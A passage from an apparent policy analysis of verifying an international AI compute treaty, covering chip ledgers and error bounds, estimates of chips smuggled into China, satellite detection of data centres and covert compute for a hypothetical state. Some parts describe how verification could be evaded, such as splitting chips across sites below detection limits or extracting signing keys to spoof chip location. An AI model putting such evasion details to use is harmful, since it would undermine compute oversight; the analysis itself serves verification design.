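| Territory and allied hosting | All chips inside its borders, plus its own chips in the allied state | 720,000 |
| Use | All chips that its government and companies use, including remote rentals | 750,000 |
| Any connection | All chips that meet at least one of these rules | 900,000 |

With a cap of 700,000, the country would comply under the territory and ownership rules and violate the treaty under the others. Negotiators would have an incentive to argue for whichever rule favoured their side.

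The balance equation works best when chips are counted by territory, because imports and exports are movements across borders, each chip is in only one place, and the national totals add up to a world total that the authority can compare with factory output. State X's million is a territorial figure. For chips in transit, the authority could borrow the nuclear rule that the sender is responsible for a shipment until the receiving state takes it over. It could also match the two countries' records, as the IAEA does. Mismatches can be large. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports.

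The ledgers then need adjustments, because a state may control chips outside its territory. Safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty offer a precedent, since they cover nuclear activities in a state's territory or under its control anywhere. For breakout, the authority should count foreign-owned chips inside the country, which the state could seize, and chips in allied countries that might let it keep using them. It could leave out chips rented from foreign owners who would probably cut the state off. Those rentals still matter for covert use, because an inspector could count the chips correctly without knowing that another state was using them.

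Whether to count capacity hosted by an ally is a political judgement that no inventory can settle, because the ally might refuse to help in a crisis. But a strictly territorial rule would produce odd results under Plan A, because the authority would attribute new American data centres to Mongolia and Chinese ones to Canada. A treaty could name such sites and state in advance whose ledger each belongs in. It could enter a disputed site in two states' ledgers as a precaution, as long as the site counted only once in the world total.

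### How errors combine

State X's estimated supply of 1,000,000 has a standard error of 20,000, or 2%. If the 940,000 chips counted and the 30,000 retired are exact, the residual of 30,000 has the same standard error. An error with a normal, bell-shaped distribution exceeds 1.645 standard errors in a given direction only 5% of the time. The one-sided 95% upper bound on State X's missing compute is therefore:

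30,000 + 1.645 × 20,000 = 62,900 H100-equivalents

State X may have hidden fewer than 62,900 H100-equivalents, or none at all. The residual is only 1.5 standard errors above zero, so a nuclear-style test with a limit of two would raise no alarm. But that test shows only whether the records are good evidence of a loss, and a cap depends on how large the loss could be. With the alarm set at 40,000, a state that had hidden 30,000 would still pass about 69% of the time. The covert ledger should therefore start from the upper bound, even for a state that has passed the test.

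The 20,000 combines smaller errors. If they are independent, the authority squares each one, adds the squares and takes the square root. For example, errors of 16,000 in State X's production and 12,000 in its imports would combine to 20,000. This is less than their sum, 28,000, because an overestimate in one will sometimes offset an underestimate in the other. If both errors came from the same mistake, such as a wrong assumption about chip prices, they would add up to 28,000 and raise the upper bound to about 76,100.

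Collecting more records reduces the error relative to the total only when the errors are independent. A hundred shipment records, each with an independent error of 200 chips, have a combined error of 2,000 chips because the errors partly cancel. If the same faulty method makes every record 200 chips too low, the total is 20,000 too low.

Errors partly cancelled in Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's chip sales. Its model divides Nvidia's revenue among chip generations, then divides each share by an average price. For sales outside China through October 2025, it estimated 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million of the newer Blackwell chips. Nvidia's chief executive put the figures at 4 million and 3 million. The Blackwell estimate was about 15% too low, but the combined number of chips was only about 2% too low. One possible reason is that the model assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too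 little to Blackwell. Because Blackwell chips are considerably faster, an estimate of total computing power would have been further off than the combined chip count.

The square-root rule also works poorly for an input like smuggling, which cannot be less than zero but could be very large. Analysts can instead use Monte Carlo sampling, in which a computer draws a plausible value for every input at random, calculates the residual and repeats this thousands of times. The authority would set its upper bound at the value that 95% of the results do not exceed. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership uses Monte Carlo sampling to divide chips among the largest buyers. The technique can handle lopsided or related errors, but only if the analysts have described them correctly.

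In State X, a standard error of 2% adds 32,900 H100-equivalents to the upper bound, which is more than the residual itself and enough for about 400 training runs of 10^24 FLOP in a year. An error that small would be excellent in most economic statistics. To reduce the margin to 5,000 H100-equivalents, the authority would need a standard error of about 0.3%, which is what the IAEA expects of a uranium fuel plant where operators measure the material directly.

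Outside analysts' estimates are much less accurate than that. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's sales database extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the central estimate. If the authority's estimate of State X's supply were equally uncertain, the upper end would be 1,500,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors had counted or seen retired only 970,000, so the authority would have to allow for as many as 530,000 missing. The 2% error used for State X therefore depends on the authority having access to factory and sales records that companies do not now publish.

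## What the records show: production, trade, smuggling and data centres

Nobody can yet demand the records a treaty authority would need, so analysts piece together public figures for AI chips from company accounts, customs data, court cases and satellite images. In late 2026 they could estimate Nvidia's worldwide sales fairly closely, but the high end of the best estimate for chips smuggled into China was more than five times the low end.

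### Production and sales

Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running. The second figure assumes that chips start running one quarter after they are sold, so the difference implies sales of about 4 million in the last quarter of the year. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Extending that trend gives cumulative sales of about 31 million by mid-2026 and 39 million by the end of September. Google's chips alone added 2 million in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

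The news report *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three* (Liang, 2026) implies a higher world total, about 44 million H100-equivalents. It puts the capacity of more than 60 very large data centres at about 12 million in July 2026, or 27% of the compute deployed worldwide. The 12 million may include capacity still under construction that the 27% leaves out, in which case 44 million is too high. An authority would have to count chips sold, installed and planned separately, because a single quarter's sales can be a fifth of everything sold so far.

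Epoch AI is most confident in its figures for Nvidia, because Nvidia reports its revenue and has disclosed some shipments. It is least confident in its figures for Amazon's Trainium chips, because large data centres give a reliable minimum but little else is public. The database leaves out smaller chip designers and does not subtract retired chips. Ignoring retirements causes little error while sales grow 2.5-fold a year, because about 60% of all the compute ever sold would be less than a year old. Once a pause stopped or slowed production, the stock would age and ignoring retirements would become a serious error.

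Ownership of AI compute is concentrated, which should help inspectors. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Inspectors could therefore account for most of the world's AI compute by starting with these five American companies' inventories, though they would have a harder time in China.

### Trade records

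Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step in which a factory joins the processor to its memory. Analysts can therefore trace the chips by following exports from Taiwan, then add an estimate of the chips China makes for itself. Using this method, Epoch AI finds that 72% of the compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that China's share was about 18% by number of chips. China's share of compute is lower because it relies on weaker chips, partly as a result of American export controls.

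The same article puts the American share of new compute at 78% in the first half of 2026, and cites an earlier estimate that the United States held about 75% of frontier capacity at the end of 2025. If the 75% share applied to a total of 20 million H100-equivalents, the United States would hold about 15 million.

Customs records are weakest for tracking smuggled chips, where an authority would most need them, because they give a shipment's declared destination and a smuggler can move the chips on from there. The mismatch between Malaysian and Chinese records of server trade, mentioned earlier, is the clearest sign of this. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, says only that the pattern is consistent with smuggling, since customs officers in two countries can also classify or value the same goods differently.

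### Smuggling into China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates chip smuggling into China in two ways. One estimate is based on chips diverted from lawful supply chains outside China, and the other on the grey market inside China. A smuggled chip normally passes through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree.

The diversion evidence consists of indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. The alleged cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them make up almost 90% of the compute:

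- American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China.
- Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 would be worth about 111,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

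Epoch AI guesses that investigators and reporters have detected about 25% of diversion, with a 90% range of 10% to 80% (a footnote gives 10% to 60%), partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Dividing 282,000 by 25% would give 1.1 million H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI discounts doubtful allegations, which lowers its median estimate to about 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

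For the resale estimate, Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the chips each sells. Reporters found between 70 and 100 dealers in mid-2024. Some sold a few dozen chips a month, and one described a single order of 2,000. Epoch AI uses a range of 38 to 150 dealers for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025, most of them selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It raises the upper limit to 40,000 for April to July 2025, when the US government restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China, and buyers turned to smugglers. It also assumes dealers handle about 82% of smuggled chips and scales the total up to cover the rest. The median estimate is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

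Epoch AI combined the two in a Monte Carlo simulation that gave more weight to diversion. It estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's. At the top of the interval, smuggled chips would make up most of China's compute.

The combined interval is narrower than either of its parts, which is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are independent. They may not be, because both estimates rely on some of the same press reports and probably include some of the same chips. For an upper bound, a cautious authority might prefer the wider resale interval.

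Other estimates are close to this one, but they are not independent. CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk started from that figure to reach a cumulative 452,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI modelled its resale estimate on the CNAS method. All three also depend on the few cases that become public. After the Supermicro case was reported, ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched six months of government records for diverted chips and considers its count almost certainly too low.

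### China's total

ChinaTalk added up every route by which Chinese users could have obtained compute by early 2026:

| Route | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Remote use of chips abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
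| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Lawful purchases are the best known, because the sellers publish accounts, but estimates of the capacity they provide depend heavily on the unit used. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because the H20's arithmetic is slow. But the H20 has fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for running trained models.

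Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the domestic total, according to figures ChinaTalk took from company reports and sales estimates. The main limit on Huawei's production is high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply that year, it could produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's memory advantage to fall to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese factories expand. While memory stays scarce, an authority could check a claimed number of finished chips against the memory available to make them.

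Remote use is the largest and most uncertain item in ChinaTalk's estimate. The biggest unknown is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. The estimate also includes a multiplier for undiscovered arrangements. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say. It doubts that Chinese developers could use these chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. Those delays would matter for a run spread over several countries, but much less for one inside a single foreign data centre.

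Without remote use, the total is about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, which is the figure to compare with counts by territory. Epoch AI says its figure of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be a third of China's compute, which implies a similar total of about 2 million. One reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to a speech in which the Chinese government claimed 1.59 million petaflops of AI compute at the end of 2025. If officials counted 16-bit operations, that would be about 1.6 million H100s.

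ChinaTalk's companion article made a demand-side estimate, based on how much compute China's models would need for training and use. The two analysts worked separately, compared notes only at the end, and both arrived at about 2.8 million. Their agreement is better evidence than three smuggling estimates that share a source. But two very uncertain estimates can agree by chance, and ChinaTalk trusts the number only to within an order of magnitude. Its formal interval is much narrower, with an upper end of 4.8 million that is less than three times the lower end, so an authority should not treat 4.8 million as a true upper bound.

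Counts of individual Chinese facilities are lower still. Federal Reserve staff (2026) plot only systems that researchers have verified, and say the Chinese figures should be treated as lower bounds.

### Estimating a data centre from its cooling equipment

Almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, which the building has to get rid of. Analysts can therefore work backwards from the cooling equipment outside:

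1. They identify the cooling towers and chillers in a satellite image, and measure and count them.
2. They estimate how much heat that equipment can remove, and from this the electrical power available to the computers inside.
3. They work out which chips the owner could have installed, using sales records and the date the building opened.
4. They divide the power by the amount each chip needs, including its share of the server, and convert the result to H100-equivalents.

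Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, applied this method for Epoch AI to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They left out one zone because its buildings had too few cooling towers for modern AI servers. The four remaining buildings could support 286 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment. Three appeared to be running, because vapour seemed to rise from a tower in one image and coloured "ghosts" around the fans in another showed that they were turning. Assuming four months between a chip's sale and its installation, Cottier and Bye estimated that the site had about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

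The chips at Huawei's Horinger data centre are equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000, or about a factor of two either way. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the power in use at 170 MW, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip, and projects 141,000 H100-equivalents at the site in early 2028. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, already has roughly 1.1 million, about 14 times Horinger's present capacity. Colossus 2 is far larger even at the top of Horinger's interval, but an interval 105,000 H100-equivalents wide at a single site would matter for a treaty.

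Horinger is probably among China's largest AI sites. Cottier and Bye found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it. Three sites of that size would hold about 250,000 H100-equivalents, roughly an eighth of what China seems to have within its borders, so most of the country's chips must be in smaller sites that are harder to study this way. Public data is also incomplete worldwide, covering only 10–20% of AI supercomputer performance in March 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*.

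A case study in the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares a company's statements with images of its data centre site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The builder announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. The company had also promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, then moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

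The second is xAI's original Colossus site in Memphis. The analyst identified three substations and inferred that the newest would supply about 150 MW, because it was the same size as another whose planned capacity was public. This estimate matched the local utility's figures. Aerial photographs had shown 35 gas turbines at a site with permits for 15, and a later satellite image showed 12. Estimating power from the cooling equipment was much less exact. Epoch AI's range for the site was 200 to 500 MW, compared with an expected 300 MW.

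No image in these cases showed the chips, even though nobody was trying to hide a data centre. Visible-light cameras cannot capture racks or indoor chillers, and an analyst can count cooling fans but usually cannot tell how fast they are running. Some Amazon designs may have no clearly visible cooling equipment. The Federation of American Scientists judges satellite images better suited to following construction at a known site than to finding an unknown one. Smaller data centres may occupy ordinary commercial buildings. Thermal cameras could help, and a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can map heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres.

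### What a treaty would add

The Megaspeed case shows that even partial access to records can reveal a large discrepancy. The company's recorded imports and Nvidia's count of processors at the company's sites differed by 50,000. This comparison applies the balance equation to one company. With serial numbers, investigators could also recognise a missing chip if it turned up in a raid or a repair shop.

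Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, authorities would obtain several years of sales records from chip designers, distributors and the companies that assemble servers. The draft suggests that international inspectors could check samples of these records rather than read them all. Inspectors might discover from a sample that a state was lying, but they couldn't calculate a residual without the total. Both ledgers would work much better if inspectors had complete quantities, even if companies kept prices and customers' names confidential.

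Inspectors could count new chips at the factory and the packaging plant, then follow each one to its first owner. Doing this in Taiwan would cover most of the world's supply, but counting Huawei's domestic production would require China to let inspectors into its own factories. That is probably the largest concession on data that the treaty would require of China.

After that, the authority has to confirm that chips stay where it last counted them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* compares two methods. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, which requires access but no new technology. Or chips could prove their location by sending signed replies to servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so if a server gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Using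 several servers could narrow down the location while still revealing only a general area.

The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies. If a state extracted the key, it could put it in another device that answered from the declared site while the chip worked elsewhere. The method also needs chips with better protection against tampering, or an extra security processor beside each existing chip. Scher and colleagues suggest adding location tracking to existing chips through software updates, perhaps bundled with security patches. They expect this to work against individuals but not against a determined state, and owners could refuse the update. A chip that is switched off also sends no reply, so an authority would have to treat a missing reply as a reason to visit the site.

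### Finding chips already sold

Scher and colleagues devote an appendix to the chips that already exist when the agreement starts. National authorities would find and register clusters in order of size, and foreign inspectors would check that the authorities had not left any out, by accident or on purpose.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Deadline to register | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP at full rated speed | Methods rated very useful for international checks |
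|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days | Sales records, inspections, satellites, power use |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | Sales records, inspections, black-market monitoring |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days | Sales records, inspections, black-market monitoring |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years | Sales records, black-market monitoring |

Each deadline falls just before a cluster of that size could finish a forbidden run if it started on the first day. This holds only loosely for the largest clusters, since 100,000 H100-equivalents would need less than three hours. But the largest sites are the easiest to find, and under the draft, states are expected to be watching them before the agreement takes effect. Because a few sites hold most of the chips, authorities would register most of the world's compute quickly, even though most clusters would take much longer to register.

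The list of detection methods omits satellites and power data for smaller clusters. The largest sites need transmission lines visible from space. An owner could disguise such a site as another heavy user of electricity, so the appendix proposes visiting places such as aluminium smelters to check that they have not become data centres. For small clusters, authorities would rely more on people and paperwork. They could buy chips, including broken ones that someone might repair, from owners who came forward, or pose as dealers to catch illegal buyers.

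Foreign inspectors could not run such stings in another country, and a programme controlled by a state's own police would not catch that state hiding a project. This is why the appendix rates whistleblowers as very useful for international checks but only somewhat useful for domestic ones. The appendix also assumes that even a secret state project probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. This seems reasonable if the state uses Nvidia chips, but less so if it makes its own and controls the factory's records.

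Mandatory reporting and sales records would most improve the figures for lawful chips. They would help less with chips smuggled before the treaty, because a seller's records can show that a chip is missing without showing which country it went to. This limits how accurate the estimate for a state like China could become. State X's illustrative standard error of 2% corresponds to a 90% range of about 3.3% either way. But if a third of a state's chips were smuggled and the authority knew that number only to within 30%, smuggling alone could put the total off by 10%.

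The last table compares present errors, given as 90% ranges, with those an authority might achieve if states cooperated. Entries marked J are judgements, not published estimates.

| Input | Main source now | Present error | Likely error under a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| World chip sales | Epoch AI, from company accounts and analysts | About 1.5-fold either way for most estimates | 1–3%, with complete sales records (J) |
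| China's lawful imports | ChinaTalk, from sellers' accounts | 14% below to 24% above | 1–3% (J) |
| China's domestic production | ChinaTalk, from company reports and sales estimates | 38% below to 22% above | 3–10%, with inspectors in factories (J) |
| Chips smuggled into China | Epoch AI, from court cases and press reports | About 2.3-fold either way | 30–50% for past smuggling (J) |
| China's remote use of foreign chips | ChinaTalk, from tenders and press reports | About 1.7-fold either way | 10–20%, if cloud companies must identify customers (J) |
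| Chips at a known data centre | Cottier and Bye, from satellite images | About 2-fold either way | Under 1%, with counts on site (J) |
| Chips retired or broken | Owners' private records | Unknown (J) | 1–5% once destruction needs a certificate; older losses stay uncertain (J) |

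## Estimating how much computing a state could use in secret

The covert ledger has to cover both the chips that inspectors have not found and the banned work they could miss on chips they have counted. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, separates the same two problems for AI companies. A cheat needs to exploit only one of them, so the ledger adds them up:

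covert capacity = undeclared chips + output of undeclared factories + (declared chips × share of their computing time that inspectors could miss)

The figure for undeclared chips comes from the residual. Undeclared factories need their own entry because the supply estimate would not include their chips. If a state has closed military data centres or rents hardware abroad under false names, those would need further entries.

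### Why each entry is an upper bound

State X's illustrative residual gives a best guess of 30,000 missing H100-equivalents and a 95% upper bound of 62,900. The true number would be above the best guess about half the time, and above the upper bound about one time in 20. An entry that is too high may mean that State X has to give up some chips or accept more inspections, but one that is too low is much more serious, because other states may learn of a forbidden AI only after it exists.

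An upper bound also gives a state a reason to open its records. Suppose State X handed over factory data that cut the standard error of its supply estimate from 20,000 to 5,000. The best guess might stay at 30,000, but the upper bound would fall to about 38,200.

However, an honest state that lost the paperwork for its scrapped chips gets the same entry as one that cheated. The authority could let such a state lower its entry in other ways, for instance by letting inspectors visit any building the inspectors choose.

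### How large a hidden data centre could be

Supply records put an upper limit on how many chips could be missing, but they do not show whether those chips are in one building or a hundred. To find out, other states would have to search, often without the host's help. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists methods a country can use on its own, including satellite and thermal images, customs data, signs of heavy electricity use and rewards for whistleblowers.

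*How to Catch a GPU* estimates that these searches become unreliable below about 10,000 H100-equivalents at one site, if nobody has tried to hide it. A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts (MW), and its owner would normally cool it with an array of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. The chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and very few buildings that small have cooling towers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A small building with a row of cooling towers therefore stands out in a satellite image.

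Cooling equipment stops being a clue as the site shrinks. A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. One with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container, and its outdoor units are similar to the packaged air conditioning on 43% of American commercial buildings.

The paper also cites a test of a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. But the largest of those four drew 3.2 MW, so the test doesn't show whether the program can find data centres between 3.2 and 10 MW. The detection limit could therefore be nearer 3,000 H100-equivalents than 10,000. *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that its estimate depends on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may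 be able to find smaller sites.

Electricity records alone would be of limited help, because many other sites also draw a lot of power. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, and that is probably an undercount. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw large, steady loads, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines. The records would still be useful in combination with images, since a building that looks ordinary may use an unusual amount of electricity. Intercepted communications add little, because the heavy data traffic of a training run stays inside the building. Vibration and noise sensors have to be close to the site, so inspectors can use them to confirm a suspicion but not to search a country.

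All of this assumes that the owner is not trying to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* says only that nobody can rule out a determined state having secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. The paper uses ownership records to set a rough upper limit. Researchers had not traced 4.5 million chips to a named company, and the paper estimates that further work could trace all but around a million. That figure is worldwide, so it gives little indication of how much computing any one state could hide.

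The 10,000 estimate is for one site, not a state's total. State X could put its 62,900 missing H100-equivalents in seven sites of about 9,000 each. The authority therefore should not lower the entry to 10,000 on the grounds that it would have detected anything bigger. Splitting up the chips does create more sites to find, however. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that a combination of detection methods would make it "highly unlikely" that a training run spread over many sites would stay secret.

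How much computing a secret site could do also depends on how long it runs. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about three days but would need eight years for 10^27. The treaty proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares set strict limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP; Scher and colleagues propose the lowest. A site small enough to escape notice could exceed the lowest limit before inspectors arrived, but it probably couldn't reach the highest.

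### Undeclared factories

For most states, the estimate for secret chip production should be close to zero. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a covert factory for frontier AI chips as infeasible today, and likely to remain so for some years, because of its size and complexity. Secret production would also depend on a few suppliers. Only ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory for these chips at scale. Even if a simpler factory became good enough, it would still be larger and easier to find than the data centre using its chips.

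A state with its own chip industry needs a closer look, because it has the engineers and might move equipment out of a declared factory. The authority could estimate the output of a suspected line as:

output = wafers per month × working chips per wafer × H100-equivalents per chip × months

A wafer is the silicon disc on which a factory prints many chips at once. If a hypothetical production line processed 200 wafers a month, each wafer yielded 20 working chips, and each chip was worth half an H100, the line would produce 2,000 H100-equivalents a month, or 24,000 a year. Even a small line would matter within a year or two. Memory supply would limit this figure, as it does for declared factories.

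The entry for undeclared factories excludes extra chips from declared factories, because the production estimate and its margin of error already cover them. In State X's illustrative accounts, the entry is zero, on the assumption that inspectors have traced all its chipmaking equipment.

### Banned work on declared chips

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, use the term compute accounting for the check that known data centres have no large undeclared uses. The idea resembles a stocktaking, except that inspectors count computing time:

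unexplained chip-hours = chips installed × hours in the period − chip-hours of verified work − verified idle time

State X's 940,000 declared chips, treated as H100s for simplicity, provide about 8.2 billion chip-hours a year. If inspectors could miss 1% of that time, State X could divert 82 million chip-hours, the output of 9,400 chips running all year.

Inspectors need independent evidence that the declared jobs used the hours claimed. Baker and colleagues propose several layers of evidence, including security features built into the chips, taps on the network cables and sensors that measure physical signals such as power use. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of declared jobs and compare the results. The layers are useful mainly because a state would have to defeat several at once. If doubts remained, *How to Catch a GPU* would have inspectors switch the hardware off and keep checking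 that it stayed off. That would reduce the share of computing that inspectors miss to almost nothing, but ordinary users would lose whatever the chips were doing for them.

Inspectors have particular reason to doubt claims that machines are idle. In an example from Dean and Larsen, 7% of a company's compute is idle: spares, machines under repair and new racks that have not started work. An inspector who accepted such a claim without checking it could miss secret use of several percent of the site's capacity, even if every listed job passed its checks.

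Dean and Larsen's own plan starts with a log of each job's chip-hours, the type of chip and who ran it. The company sorts the jobs into research that makes AI more capable and everything else, publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and has an outside auditor check them. Dean and Larsen do not think this basic version would withstand a company with strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that with extra measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% "even under significant adversarial pressure", though they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal.

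The 6% figure doesn't fit a treaty well. Companies would have to separate research that improves capabilities from safety research and other work, and the boundary is often unclear. A treaty that banned nearly all training would have a simpler boundary. But a government can put far more pressure on its engineers and far more effort into deception than a company can. A missed share of 6% in State X would be 56,400 H100-equivalents, almost as many as its hidden chips.

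Random sampling could detect disguised research that uses as little as 1% of the compute sampled, provided inspectors can recognise it. Dean and Larsen suggest that each disclosure describe, for example, 30 projects from outside capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. If 6% of that compute were used for disguised research, a sample would have an 84% chance of including some of it. If only 1% were, the chance would be 26%, but a year of fortnightly samples would almost certainly include some. Recognising a disguised project in the sample is harder, and more samples do not help if an inspector is given an accurate list of machines with a plausible but false account of what they did.

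### State X's covert capacity

With 62,900 hidden chips, no secret factories and a missed share of 1%, State X's illustrative covert capacity is:

62,900 + 0 + (940,000 × 0.01) = 72,300 H100-equivalents

At 40% utilisation, this would perform about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day. It would pass 10^24 FLOP in under half a day and 10^27 FLOP in about 400 days. The table shows how much the result depends on the assumptions, which are all illustrative.

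| Assumption for State X | H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess for hidden chips, no misuse of declared chips | 30,000 | 23 hours | 970 days |
| Upper bound for hidden chips, no misuse | 62,900 | 11 hours | 465 days |
| Upper bound, 1% of declared time missed | 72,300 | 10 hours | 400 days |
| Upper bound, 6% of declared time missed | 119,300 | 6 hours | 245 days |

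Hidden chips make up 87% of the 72,300 H100-equivalents, so better supply records would reduce the total more than better monitoring would. Halving the error in the supply estimate would remove about 16,400 H100-equivalents, while halving the missed share would remove 4,700. If the missed share were 6%, better monitoring would reduce the total more.

The times are probably too short, because they are calculated as if all 72,300 were one machine. A state could not easily use stolen hours in monitored data centres for a training run at a hidden site, and the hidden chips may themselves be in several places.

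Adding the two upper bounds seems the safer rule, though it may slightly overstate the total because both are unlikely to be at their worst together. If the best guess for the missed share were 0.5% and the two errors were independent, the combined 95% bound would be about 67,900 instead of 72,300. But the errors are probably not independent when a state cheats, because a government that hides chips is more likely than others to misuse its declared ones, and it would use whatever gap in the monitoring it found.

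### How far a hidden project could get

Plan A includes the most detailed published analysis of what a state could do with a secret stock of chips. It estimates that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips. Astral Codex Ten explains that most are in data centres too large to hide, and that the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to most of the others. As a worst case, the plan assumes that the rival government has hidden the remaining 1.5% and is using them all to build the most dangerous military AI it can. Such a project would still need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage.

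In the scenario's branch about a secret project in China, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029. If those 500,000 are the missing 1.5%, China's total stock would be about 33 million.

By the arithmetic used for State X, 500,000 H100-equivalents would pass 10^27 FLOP in about two months. Plan A estimates more than a decade because the danger it models is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves faster and faster. A project heading for that needs compute for experiments and for running automated researchers as well as for the final training run, and it has to go well beyond the best models of the day.

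The hidden project's slow progress follows from a rule of thumb in Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*. With a tenth of the compute for research and development, the intelligence explosion would take about six times as long, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. In the scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research. Suppose one leading developer had 20 million of them, 40 times as many as the hidden project. Applying the rule to a factor of 40 gives a slowdown of about 18 times, so the hidden project would need 18 years to do a year of the leader's work. The ends of the interval give 7 and 28 years. This is only a rough check on *Plan A*'s result, since it extends the rule beyond a tenfold cut, but it shows that the model could plausibly produce a delay of more than a decade.

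In the scenario, the pause begins in early 2030, when an unrestrained race would have been about a year from superintelligence, yet the secret project does not get there until about 2044. One reader asked why one year of work should take more than ten, especially when Plan A makes companies publish their research and the secret project could read it. The scenario's team replied that compute is a key driver of progress and that the secret project has very little. They accepted that leaked methods would help it, which is a main reason Plan A favors hardware over better algorithms.

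The reply explains the slow pace but leaves open how much the published research would help. If it did half of the work, the 18 years in the rough check would fall to nine. Larsen writes that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the plan and still have "substantial uncertainty". Two of the open questions he lists concern shortcuts that a count of chips would miss. A state might steal a finished model from a declared data centre, or train its own model on the answers of a stronger one. The scenario assumes that the governments soon become confident that they can prevent theft, and Larsen admits that the plan depends to some extent on their eventually agreeing on whether they can.

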